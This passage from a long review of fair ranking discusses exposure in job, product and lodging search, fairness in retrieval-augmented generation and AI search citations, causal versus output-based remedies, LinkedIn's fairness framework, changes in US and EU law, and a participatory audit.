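If Jobindex had automatically contacted the top recommendations for each vacancy, choosing as many people as the recruiter contacted, women would have had 0.70 times men's chance of hearing about a job. Recruiters contacted men and women more equally than this, whether or not they used the list, and the gap was smaller among the people they contacted than among those they viewed. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which may have limited the effect of prejudice.

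Recruiters who checked the list contacted the most equal groups, but Kaya and Bogers did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided for themselves, often according to the industry or how hard the post seemed to fill, and these differences could explain the small advantage. (The paper puts the gain from checking the list at 0.063, but its own averages differ by 0.041.)

The ratios also cover everyone with a CV online, including people unsuited to the vacancy. When the comparison was limited to CVs in the same job category, women were still under-represented among those contacted in 85% of 87 categories. About 15% of the people contacted responded positively and 71% did not reply. More equal lists did not get fewer positive responses, but Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire, which is the outcome that matters most to the candidates.

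### Live tests at Pinterest and Airbnb

Like LinkedIn's test of DetGreedy, tests at Pinterest and Airbnb say much more about users and the company than about providers.

| Test | Change in the results | Change in use or business |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest search, 2020 | Diversity measure up 250% | Engagement rose |
| Pinterest related products, 2020 | Diversity measure up 270% | No clear change in engagement |
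| Airbnb search, 2022 | Price variance in the top eight up 3.4% | Bookings up 0.29%, their total value up 0.8% |

In the first two tests, Silva and colleagues had Pinterest take items from each skin-tone range in turn. In related products, the images people engaged with also became more varied, so users did not just scroll past the added ones. A later version also considered each item's relevance. Compared with taking turns, it slightly lowered diversity but raised the proportion of users who bought something by 1.3% and clicks and saves by more than 5%.

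Skin tone here describes the person in the picture. Someone looking for make-up or clothes may benefit from seeing people like themselves, but the tests do not show whether any group of sellers, photographers or designers earned more. Silva and colleagues leave the long-term effect on Pinterest's collection to future work.

Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb*, argue that sorting listings by their chance of being booked fills the first page with what most guests want, usually something cheap. To give guests more variety, they built a system that learns from searches in which the guest passed over the first listing and booked another. It then lowers the scores of listings that resemble those already placed above them.

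The company waited 90 days after the test for guests to complete their trips and found 0.4% more five-star ratings. These ratings provide evidence from after the booking, but they measure guests' satisfaction. Booking value grew faster than the number of bookings, so the average booking became about 0.5% more expensive. Hosts with expensive homes may have gained most, and other hosts may have lost out, but the paper does not report results by host. Haldar and colleagues say their method can add variety only where doing so also increases bookings, and that it therefore cannot serve a goal such as equality between male and female job applicants.

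### What equal exposure can leave unequal

None of these studies followed workers, hosts or sellers long enough to show whether a higher place left them better off. *Fair ranking* gives several reasons why it might not, mostly with small invented examples.

Equal exposure may not lead to equal outcomes, because searchers can discriminate among the people they see. Suppose that two employers each see three candidates, and that the three places receive 60%, 30% and 10% of an employer's attention. The first employer sees a man followed by two women, and the second sees a woman followed by two men. Men and women have equal exposure, with a total of 100% each. But if the second employer ignores the woman and treats the men as first and second, the men's total attention rises to 150% and the women's falls to 40%. The TaskRabbit experiment with swapped genders found some discrimination of this kind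 even when men and women held the same places.

The value of a place also changes with time. For example, two news agencies publish equally good articles on the same event. One gets 60% of readers' attention at first and 40% later, while the other gets 40% and then 60%. Their total exposure is equal, but if interest halves in between, the first agency gets 0.8 units of attention weighted by interest and the second gets 0.7. For a job candidate, first place is worth nothing after the employer has filled the post, but amortised fairness would still count it as repayment.

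Early exposure can also compound. If a platform ranks by past clicks and happens to place one of two equally good accountants first and the other second, the first will stay ahead. Giving them equal exposure from then on would stop the gap in clicks from growing but would not close it.

Completed jobs build up in a similar way, and employers can see them. In the TaskRabbit experiment, participants favoured workers who had completed more tasks, so any past disadvantage in getting work would have counted against women even when DetGreedy ranked the workers. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not repeat the hiring over time. *Fair ranking* says there is still no real-world proof that continuous rebalancing overcomes an early disadvantage.

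Exposure can become unequal even when a platform has balanced its list, because people also follow links from the pages they open. In the review's example, a shop recommends five products equally often, and a fifth of the people who open a product's page move on to one of two "similar items" shown there. Two popular suggestions end up with 24% of the exposure each, while a product that no other page suggests falls from 20% to 16%. A job platform that shows "similar candidates" beside each profile could partly undo its own re-ranking this way.

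Providers may also change their behaviour to benefit from the rule. If two sellers have two products each and a platform gives every product equal exposure, each seller gets 50% of the exposure. If one seller then lists a product twice, that seller has three of the five entries and gets 60%. Limiting exposure per seller instead of per product would prevent this if the platform can recognise a seller who opens a second account.

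The duplicate listing is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that providers adapt to rankings. In a preliminary study of hotels on Expedia, Eisfeld found that a lower price improved a hotel's position. In simulations based on those data, hotels charged somewhat more when price no longer affected their visibility. A fairness rule that guaranteed every hotel a share of exposure regardless of price could likewise weaken the incentive to keep prices down.

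## When a language model reads the results

In the studies so far, a person looked at the results and chose from them. Search systems increasingly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system copies the first few results into a language model's prompt and the model writes one answer from them. On the accountants' platform, a recruiter could ask for three people to interview, and a model could pick them from the top five profiles. The women at ranks 7 and 10 would then get no exposure, instead of the 13.7% they get when the recruiter reads the first page.

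### Exposure, use and attribution

A document gets exposure when the system puts it in the prompt. The model uses the document if the answer would have been different without it. The document gets attribution when the answer credits it, usually with a link. A model can use a document without crediting it, or credit a document that does not support the sentence beside the link.

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, count every document in the prompt as equally exposed and every other document as unseen. To measure usefulness, they give the model one document at a time and check whether the answer improves. To measure attribution, they have a second model judge whether the answer follows from the document. This test can credit a document that made no difference to the answer, because the answering model may have already learned the fact in training. *From Citation Selection to Citation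 Absorption* (2026) separates how often an AI search engine cites a page from how much the page seems to influence the answer.

A language model may read many more pages than it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages per answer and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to cite every page it visited, probably because its logs listed only the pages it cited. Newer models have replaced these, but outsiders still depend on what a company chooses to log.

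### Varying what the model reads

If the order of results never changes, a model that reads only the top five gets the same documents every time, and an equally useful sixth never reaches it. Kim and Diaz tested what happens when a weighted lottery sets the order. They combined three retrieval methods with four language models and gave each of the 12 systems seven tasks, such as writing a news headline. For each question they drew 100 rankings, passed the top five documents from each to the model, and averaged the quality of the answers.

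The table counts their published results for two of the tasks. Disparity ranges from 0 for a random order to 1 for a fixed order.

| Disparity of the rankings | Comparisons with a fixed order | Significantly better answers | Significantly worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 (nearly random) | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 96 | 10 | 1 |

Moderate variation usually caused no drop in answer quality that the tests could detect. In some cases it improved the answers, perhaps by removing high-scoring documents that distracted the model. But the tests could miss large losses. The score of one system with a small model fell from 0.29 to zero in one range of disparity, yet the difference was not significant, probably because few questions fell into that range.

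The collection also made it easier to vary the ranking without hurting the model's output. The documents for each question came from one user's history on a platform, and in the headline task about 31% of them helped the model. On the open web, a randomly chosen document would be useless far more often.

Fairer retrieval generally spread attribution more evenly, though attribution did not match exposure exactly. As the order became more random, a smaller share of the retrieved documents supported the answer. When most documents were of little use, the model relied on a few, and attribution could become less equal than exposure. Kim and Diaz warn that companies that pay providers whose documents contribute to answers could end up paying for irrelevant documents if the order is more random.

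### Whose questions get better answers

The people asking the questions can also get unequal service. Dehghan and McDonald (2026) tested this in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, using Wikipedia articles on cities, geography and military history from the 2022 TREC track. Two language models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, wrote an article from its title or a title from its article, with or without ten retrieved examples. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the wording matches the original.

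Retrieval raised the average scores, but Dehghan and McDonald conclude that in most cases it also widened the gaps between groups of questions. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to between 16.8 and 20.8 with it. But when Gemma wrote geography titles, the gap shrank from 24.8 points to between 9.6 and 13.9. Across both models and all four ways of grouping the articles, retrieval narrowed 18 of the 24 gaps for geography titles.

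The gap between two groups can also shrink while their order reverses. With keyword retrieval, Gemma's titles improved by 36.7 points more for one popularity group than for another. That is more than the original gap, so the group that had been behind must have moved ahead.

Some of these gaps may be noise. Each group had only about 36 geography questions, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of four groups. Dehghan and McDonald also checked whether groups whose documents had more exposure, usefulness and attribution got better answers. The correlations were positive in some settings and negative in others, and each was based on only four groups. Two random rankings of four groups match exactly one time in 24, so these correlations can't identify a cause.

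### Where the lean of an answer comes from

*Towards FairRAG*, which is separate from Kim and Diaz's similarly titled study, concludes that bias in answers comes mainly from retrieval. It used 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from 48 fields, half of them about women. GPT-4o-mini received five biographies and was asked to name up to five role models or influential people in a field. The experiment compared four ways of filling the prompt, with 80 trials of each.

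| How the system filled the prompt | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of people cited | People correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Weighted lottery | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for each gender | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Lottery steered towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The first two columns rise together, so changing the documents changes the answers. But the instructions allowed the model to name only people in the prompt. A model that names five people from five biographies will reproduce their mix of men and women, even if it would pick men much more often when given a choice.

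The remaining differences depend on the attention curve. If women got two of the five places in the third row, they had 40% of the documents but only 29% of the exposure, because the study gives lower places less weight. They got 35% of the citations, so the model appears to have favoured women if citations are compared with exposure, but men if they are compared with documents.

To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to record what the model answers without documents, then vary the mix of documents while keeping everything else the same. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) did both with four open models. The models chose between a liberal and a conservative statement on 200 political questions, and between a man and a woman with the same occupation on 220 others. Scores range from −1, if a model always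 chose the liberal statement or the man, to 1, if it always chose the conservative statement or the woman. Refusals count as 0.

| | Political questions | Gender questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved document | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama, no documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama, one document | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Llama, five documents | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| Qwen, no documents | −0.80 | −0.26 |
| Qwen, one document | −0.32 | −0.79 |
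| Qwen, five documents | −0.42 | −0.48 |

The gender results support the claim that bias comes mainly from retrieval. Llama's answers hardly favoured men when it had no documents, but with one document they leaned as far towards men as the documents did. The claim doesn't hold for politics, where the retrieved documents leaned slightly liberal and the answers leaned much further, so a good part of the lean came from the models. Retrieval made those answers more balanced. The two papers also describe an earlier study by Wu and colleagues differently. *Towards FairRAG* cites it as tracing unfairness to retrieval, while Zhao and colleagues summarise it as finding that both the retriever and the model were main sources of bias.

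Without documents, Gemma declined 97% of the gender questions, so its score was close to zero. With five documents, it declined 54% and leaned clearly towards men. The low first score is therefore weak evidence of which way Gemma would lean if it answered.

Zhao and colleagues next controlled which group each document in the prompt came from, place by place, and fitted an equation:

lean of the answers = w₁ × lean of document 1 + … + wₖ × lean of document k + the model's own lean

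Each weight w measures how strongly the model responds to the document in that position. The last term estimates the lean that would remain if the documents were balanced. On combinations left out of the fitting, the equation explained 90% to 99% of the variation in the political answers. It did worse on some gender questions, explaining only 40% for Gemma with five documents. The prompt told the models to base their choice on the context, so the results probably overstate the documents' influence in ordinary use.

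The equation can also be used to correct the answers by choosing different documents. Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, selects documents by their relevance minus a penalty for the predicted lean. The goal was a lean score between −0.1 and 0.1, and the actual answers met it in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. For Llama with five documents, the political lean went from −0.25 to 0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. For Qwen with three, it went from −0.47 to 0.05, but relevance fell to 0.81, where 1 is the relevance of the top three documents.

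Qwen's answers lean liberal even when the documents it is given are balanced. To balance the answers, FARO has to give it more conservative documents than liberal ones. Publishers then get unequal exposure, so a rule that protects readers conflicts with one that protects publishers.

### Language models as rankers

Llama gave most weight to the first documents in the prompt, while Qwen spread its weight more evenly on political questions and favoured later documents on gender questions. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites evidence that when a model judges candidates, its verdict also changes with the order in which they appear.

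A platform that asks a language model to rank the 20 accountants therefore has to decide how to list them in the prompt. If it lists them in the old order, the women start near the bottom again, and the model's position bias could help or harm them depending on the model. The platform could shuffle the list several times and average the verdicts, at the cost of running the model more often. This would remove the effect of order but not any preference the model has for certain names or careers. Nor would a more accurate model necessarily help, since accuracy made little difference to fairness in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*

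### What AI search products cite

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. About 30% of the domains cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The overviews' citations were also spread more widely across sites than the first-page links were, partly because the overviews cited social media much less. The ten most cited sites received 30% of the citations, whereas the ten most frequent sites on the first pages had 55% of the links.

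The sites cited in the overviews were also more credible on average than those on the first page as a whole, scoring 0.73 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the top link alone averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overviews on the same queries. Whether the overviews look better than the search results therefore depends on how far down the page people read.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Google's Gemini model on 11,500 queries in December 2025. An overview and the ordinary results each listed about nine sources and typically shared fewer than three. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied the top source for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in overviews and 33% in Gemini. This helps smaller sites, but overviews and Gemini also cited Google's own sites more often than ordinary search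 did.

Some publishers are missing from Gemini by choice. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular ones, including the BBC and the New York Times, that block the crawler Google uses for Gemini, and Gemini never cited them. Sites that block it were also less likely to appear in AI Overviews, even though the block does not apply there. An auditor who counted only citations could mistake a publisher's decision to block the crawler for unfair treatment by the search engine, or overlook a penalty for blocking it.

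A citation may also bring few readers, so a cited publisher could still lose visitors. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports an earlier finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. In a field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, AI overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Most of the unsupported claims did not appear in any cited page the researchers could check. The researchers excluded social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. The remaining claims could come from uncited pages, Google's own data or the model itself.

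Outsiders can rarely tell these apart, because they can't see what the model read. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined ChatGPT answers from July 2026 that credited 604 pages. Only five of those pages were among the 1,481 search results that the product exposed, so that list cannot be the pool ChatGPT chose its sources from. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) comes closer to showing what the model read, because it uses data traces from ChatGPT's web version that include both the retrieved candidates and the selected references.

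Auditors who use the developer API, which is easier to automate, may be studying a different system from the one the public uses. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, used through the API, searched the web for only half of the requests and cited 21 English-language domains in total, while the ChatGPT product cited 641. When a model answers without searching, no page gets exposure, and re-ranking cannot change that.

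Products also differ in how many sources they cite and how evenly they spread citations across sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer on average, about twice as many as Gemini. Yet of the four products tested, ChatGPT concentrated its citations most heavily on a few sites, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65 compared with 0.49 for Microsoft's Copilot.

### Which tools carry over

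Group minimums still work because the platform can apply them before it fills the prompt. The table uses the earlier accountant rankings and assumes that the model gives equal attention to the top five profiles.

| Method | Women's exposure when a recruiter reads the first page | Women's exposure when a model reads the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 13.7% | 0% |
| FA\*IR, 40% | 15.1% | 20% |
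| DetGreedy, 25% | 16.4% | 20% |
| DetGreedy, 40% | 32.8% | 40% |
| Dealing out places like seats, 40% | 37.3% | 40% |

DetGreedy now gives women their full 40% of the exposure, since a low place in the prompt counts as much as a high one. But rounding does more harm in a short list. Under LinkedIn's rule, a group with a reference share below 20% isn't guaranteed a place among five profiles. The model's answer then names fewer people than the prompt. If the model picked three of the five at random, it would name no women in one answer out of ten when the prompt included two women, and in four out of ten when it included one.

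Lotteries can also be used when a language model reads the results, though a recruiter who repeats a question may get different names. The usual discount curve doesn't apply because each model has its own pattern of attention, and engineers would have to measure that pattern again whenever they changed the model.

Clicks are harder to correct for position bias when hardly anyone clicks. A platform could instead learn from whether a document improves the model's answer, as Kim and Diaz do. But their measure compares that answer with what the model can write on its own, so a page that only repeats facts the model can already produce counts as useless, even if the model learned them from that page during training.

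## Why causes are often left out, and whether that is a fault

Most fair-ranking methods reorder results without identifying why the original order was unequal. Critics say that researchers in the field do not look for causes, that they therefore choose the wrong remedies, and that their focus on the results a system shows protects the companies that control the platforms. The evidence for these three claims differs.

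### Research that looks for causes

Some researchers do look for causes. Kulshrestha and colleagues separated the political lean of Twitter's ranking from that of the tweets it ranked, and others have traced losses to retrieval. *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) uses a diagram whose arrows show which factors affect which others. An analyst can use it to measure how much a protected trait changes people's ranks directly and how much it does so through other features. In the paper's experiments on German credit data, comparing only the groups' results could be misleading.

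Ferrara describes a test for models that produce equal results across groups while treating those groups differently. A hiring model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a separate model to predict gender from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the hiring model treats men and women differently.

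Causal work is a small part of research on fair ranking. In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020), Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich wrote that causal methods had received limited attention. The best-known algorithms, including LinkedIn's DetGreedy, need only scores and group labels. Critics who say that fair ranking ignores causes are therefore right about the standard algorithms, but not about all the research.

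### When the cause decides the remedy

Yang and colleagues show why the cause can matter with a simulation of 2,000 people applying to a moving company. Apart from random variation, each applicant's score is

0.8 × strength + 0.12 if the applicant is a man + 0.08 if the applicant is white

Men are also one unit stronger on average, while race makes no difference to strength. A white man with a strength of 1 scores 1.00, and a Black woman who is just as strong scores 0.80.

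The causal method estimates these effects and recalculates every score as if the applicant were a Black woman. If the company considers strength a legitimate requirement, the method removes only the 0.12 and the 0.08, so these two applicants tie. If the company considers the difference in strength unfair too, the method also subtracts one unit of strength from every man. A man with a strength of 1 then ties with a woman with a strength of 0.

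A quota on race would take the highest-scoring white and Black applicants in proportion to their numbers but leave the 0.12 penalty against women in place. A quota on gender would help women but also bring in weaker applicants for a job that involves lifting.

White men were 40% of the applicants and held 62% to 64% of the top places in the original order. When strength was treated as a legitimate reason for ranking people differently, the causal ranking cut white men's share of the top places to roughly their share of applicants and gave Black men about one and a half times theirs. This correction looks too large, because Black and white men were equally strong on average and should have done about equally well. Errors in the estimated effects, or chance, may explain it. The average score of the people selected fell by 3% to 4%, compared with at most 1% under the race quota, but both falls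 were calculated as if the original, discriminatory scores were correct.

Someone must decide which causes are legitimate before the method can give an answer. Yang and colleagues also ranked 4,162 people with at least one previous arrest by their predicted risk of reoffending, lowest first, as if to choose whom to release or support. If police arrest Black people more readily, the number of arrests partly reflects discrimination. The first 500 places contained no white men when the researchers treated arrests as a legitimate factor, and no white people when they treated arrests as a product of discrimination. By the researchers' own measure of representation, both corrected rankings were further from proportional than the original, so an auditor who looked only at representation would have preferred the original.

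Causes affect which remedy is appropriate. In the example of six applicants, a minimum for women could help or harm depending on what caused the scores, even though the scores were the same. But a causal diagram shifts the dispute to which causes count as fair, and the method works only if the diagram is correct. The diagram could be wrong if an unmeasured factor, such as previous training, affects both strength and the score.

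### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Defenders of output rules reply that nobody has to settle such questions before acting. A rule requiring at least four women on a page of ten works whether women lost their places through biased clicks, poor retrieval or the recruiter's choice of words. In the accountant search, it raises women's share of first-page exposure from 13.7% to 32.8% at the next query. Finding and repairing a cause could take months, and some causes, such as who trains as an accountant, are beyond any search team's control. A team that runs only the ranking step may have no other way to help.

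American employment law has long used similar reasoning. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that excludes one group more than others can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect, unless the job really requires the practice. Burrows (2026) defends the doctrine for hiring by AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. AI systems, she writes, can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Those people would have no protection under a rule that applied only when the reasons could be explained.

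The legal doctrine, however, does consider causes. If a test produces unequal results, the next step is to check whether it measures what the job requires, and an employer may have to replace a test that doesn't. DetGreedy closes the gap without a similar check on the ranking.

LinkedIn's engineers looked for a cause in one case and still ended up correcting the output. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes their study of People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles to connect with. Women made more connections than men who had the same score, so the model was underrating women. The engineers checked whether the data contained too few women, whether the model used any inputs it shouldn't, and where its errors were largest. Women made up 45% of the recommended profiles and the inputs seemed justified,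 but the errors differed by gender. The team then compared possible corrections on stored data.

| Correction | Remaining gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Many more facts about members, but not gender | 13.1% |
| Facts chosen by their estimated causal effects | 11.8% |
| Best choice of facts without gender | 10.7% |
| Gender added as an input | 2.8% |
| Scores adjusted separately for men and women | 0% |

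In a live test, the separate adjustment also reduced the gap, and activity on the recommended profiles rose by 2%. The team had worried that more visibility might bring women more unwanted contact, but women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported slightly fewer of them, though they answered slightly fewer messages.

The team's root-cause analysis linked the error to gender but did not explain the link. The correction still worked, and it made the scores more accurate. This is good evidence that a team can choose a useful remedy without understanding the cause, at least when it can check the scores against a reliable outcome.

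### Equal treatment and the status quo

The case study belongs to LinkedIn's 2023 framework, which divides fairness into two tasks. One of them, equal AI treatment, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. When a model fails this test, engineers must start with a root-cause analysis, then try remedies that do not use group labels. They may use labels only as a last resort, after checking for harmful side effects.

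Product equity covers changes meant to make outcomes more equal. LinkedIn's examples include telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in a search, hiding names and photographs, and re-ranking with a rule such as DetGreedy. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues separate the two tasks because they think engineers know too little about a product's social setting to decide how far it should compensate for inequality.

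They admit that equal treatment may only preserve the status quo and could even harm underrepresented groups. They call this a "conscious choice" and argue that it at least stops the algorithm from adding to society's bias.

That defence fails if the outcome itself reflects prejudice. Suppose again that recruiters contact half of the men they look at but only 40% of equally good women. A model that predicts contacts accurately scores the men 0.5 and the women 0.4 and passes LinkedIn's test. On a page with five such men and five such women, sorting by score puts all the men first and gives them 65% of the exposure. Women then receive 30% of the contacts. A random order would give them 44%, so the model more than triples the shortfall from 50% that the recruiters' prejudice alone would cause. The root-cause analysis starts only when a model fails the test, so it would never begin here.

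LinkedIn's framework partly addresses this through exploration. In about 5% of sessions, for example, the platform could show people who might be qualified but about whom it has little data, then use the responses to retrain the model. In a hypothetical case with 75 men and 25 women, the company would count an increase to 40 women as a success if the number of men stayed the same. Exploration could help people who have rarely used the site. It would do much less for women whom recruiters see and pass over, since the new data would record the same prejudice. Product equity would have to deal with that, and Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues leave most of its details to later work.

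### Why teams start with the results page

Academic researchers usually test their methods on a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance labels. They can test a new ranking in an afternoon, but they cannot recruit more women accountants or observe how employers change their searches. The first TREC Fair Ranking Track, run by Biega and colleagues, had the same limits. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) adds that standard evaluation, whether it uses such collections or click logs, leaves out many features of search engines, including ethical ones.

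Few outsiders can study a live system instead. In *Search and Society*, Mitra (2024) knew of very few fairness studies that used search logs and saw an urgent need for live experiments. Even a company that audits its own logs may understate the problem, because it may know the gender or ethnicity only of users who sign in, and these users tend to be more loyal and better satisfied than the rest. Researchers may be unable to overcome the shortage of data alone, and *Fair ranking* calls for the wider community of stakeholders to help.

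Missing group labels also make causes harder to trace. Re-ranking the accountants requires labels for the 20 people in the candidate set, but finding the loss at retrieval requires them for all 100 who were eligible. LinkedIn lacks such data for many of its members, although more than 10 million have volunteered some. The workforce demographics that American employers must report could help an auditor judge whether a platform's collection is itself unbalanced, but these figures may become scarcer. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the reporting requirement, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

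How companies divide the work also matters. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. All of them spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. A separate team controlled the data, and the legal team said which sensitive attributes they could not use. The fairness team usually got involved only after the model was live. Engineers would normally remove one input if the fairness team asked, but a request that needed a lot of work led to "another broader discussion". One engineer was reluctant to try published methods on a live system because a large drop in performance would be "a disaster".

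These engineers did think about causes. They began projects by guessing, mostly from experience, where the training data might be unfair, and typically wrote more than five new measures before they finished. Eleven interviews from 2022 cannot represent the industry, and people who build recommender systems may work differently from search teams. But the interviews help explain why a team would choose a small change to the output over a repair that needs the agreement of three other teams.

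### What the law allows

In the United States, the law is no longer a good reason to prefer output rules that use group labels. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent.

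Later that month, the EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. The law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to review any programme that gives an advantage based on a protected characteristic. A rule that moves a woman up the page because she is a woman could count as such a programme.

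Ignoring unequal results is risky too. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers will remain liable for disparate impact even if the guidelines for measuring it are withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that in October the White House was reviewing a proposal to withdraw them. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders reject the Justice Department's reasoning and argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional and unintentional discrimination as compatible. But an executive order directs the EEOC to drop disparate-impact claims, and Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this makes it harder for the agency to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally.

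An American platform might therefore take less legal risk by intervening before ranking, without using group labels, for example by suggesting broader search terms or questioning unnecessary job requirements. Reserving places for women at the retrieval stage would raise the same legal question as re-ranking.

European law encourages companies to look beyond the results page. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to regularly assess the risks that their search and ranking systems may pose to public debate. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Neither law specifies what share of exposure a group should receive.

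### A fair system or a good society

In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra (2026) wants researchers to go beyond better diagnosis and ask what a good society is. He argues that they sidestep this question by defining fairness as a property of a good system, perhaps because they would disagree about the answer. His own answer is a society without domination, and he would judge fairness measures by whether they help bring it about. He spent nearly two decades in industry research before leaving in protest, and he helped develop the principle of equal expected exposure that he now criticises.

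One of his objections is that fairness measures treat groups as interchangeable. The formula behind a 40% target for women accountants would work just as well for left-handed accountants, although the two groups have different histories. This is true of the formulas, but whoever sets the target can take history into account, for instance by choosing 50% instead because women were long kept out of the profession.

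Mitra also objects to treating documents as interchangeable. Suppose that two articles are equally relevant to a search about the US civil rights movement, one anti-racist and the other white supremacist. Equal expected exposure would require the platform to show them equally often, which he considers plainly wrong. He also objects to the platform alone deciding to give the white supremacist article a lower relevance grade, because its owners would then control what counts as acceptable speech. He wants communities to deliberate about such choices, but offers no procedure for reaching a decision.

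In 2024, Mitra made a similar objection to Morik and colleagues' example of left-leaning and right-leaning news, saying it assumes that both sides have equal merit. That is not quite right, because their method gives each side exposure in proportion to how many readers want it. But the method does treat readers' demand as merit, which is also a political choice.

Mitra thinks describing a problem as unfair ranking can also hide other solutions. When someone searches for pictures of a "CEO", a search engine could add photographs of women and people of colour, and also use part of the page to teach how society has excluded and undervalued their work. In his earlier paper, he suggested inviting scholars, activists and artists to create this material.

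A balanced set of photographs could leave the impression that women already run half of all companies. The search engine could correct that by showing a history lesson alongside the photographs, but someone would have to choose whose account of history to display, which brings back the problem of who controls the page. Adding history also suits searches for information much better than searches for people. A recruiter might learn something from a note on the history of accountancy, but the women on the second page would still need exposure.

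The claim that all this protects the platforms is the hardest to test. In 2024, Mitra wrote that companies had published too little for anyone to know whether they used fair-ranking research. By 2026, he saw little evidence that dominant search platforms had applied this research meaningfully to social justice, and thought its main effect was to make the technology industry look ethical. LinkedIn's worldwide use of DetGreedy and Pinterest's changes for skin tone are counterexamples from large platforms, but the evidence for both comes from the companies themselves.

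Mitra also says that companies support only research that does not threaten their power. He gives no measurements to support this, and lack of time and incentives could explain much of what the engineers told Yan and colleagues. Output measures can also embarrass a company. Behzad and colleagues used one to find a gender gap in LinkedIn's results without the company's knowledge. They could not trace the gap to retrieval, because only LinkedIn can see that stage. In this case, LinkedIn's control over its data protected it more than the auditors' choice of measure did. Mitra wants researchers to say what social change they expect from fairness research and how it would come about, not to do less of it.

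### What 21 searchers saw and missed

Rezk and colleagues tried a form of public scrutiny called participatory auditing, in which the people a system affects judge it by their own standards. They held three workshops in November and December 2025 with 21 people recruited on a university campus, most of them under 35. After each search task, participants marked on a diagram of the system where they wanted more information or control. The diagram showed the collection, the ranking model, the ranking logic and the results page.

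Participants wanted to see the whole search process. They asked where the articles came from and what standards the system used to rank them, and some wanted a way to report harmful results. The filters on the results page helped them notice bias, but they often felt that such tools acted too late or in the wrong place. Critics make the same complaint about re-ranking. The diagram may have encouraged this view by drawing participants' attention to the earlier stages.

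The usual measures missed some things. For example, the top results for "famous doctor" were mainly European men, despite the perfect relevance score.

Participants were much worse at spotting manipulation. In the "Tylenol" search, which included Helen Keaney's doctored biography, nobody questioned the biography until after several prompts, even though participants knew they were in an audit and the researchers displayed only five results to make it stand out. A technical check that removed the planted words and reran the search would have exposed the manipulation.

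The participants judged the system as searchers. Rezk and colleagues say future audits should also include content creators and members of marginalised communities, who may have more to lose from a low ranking.
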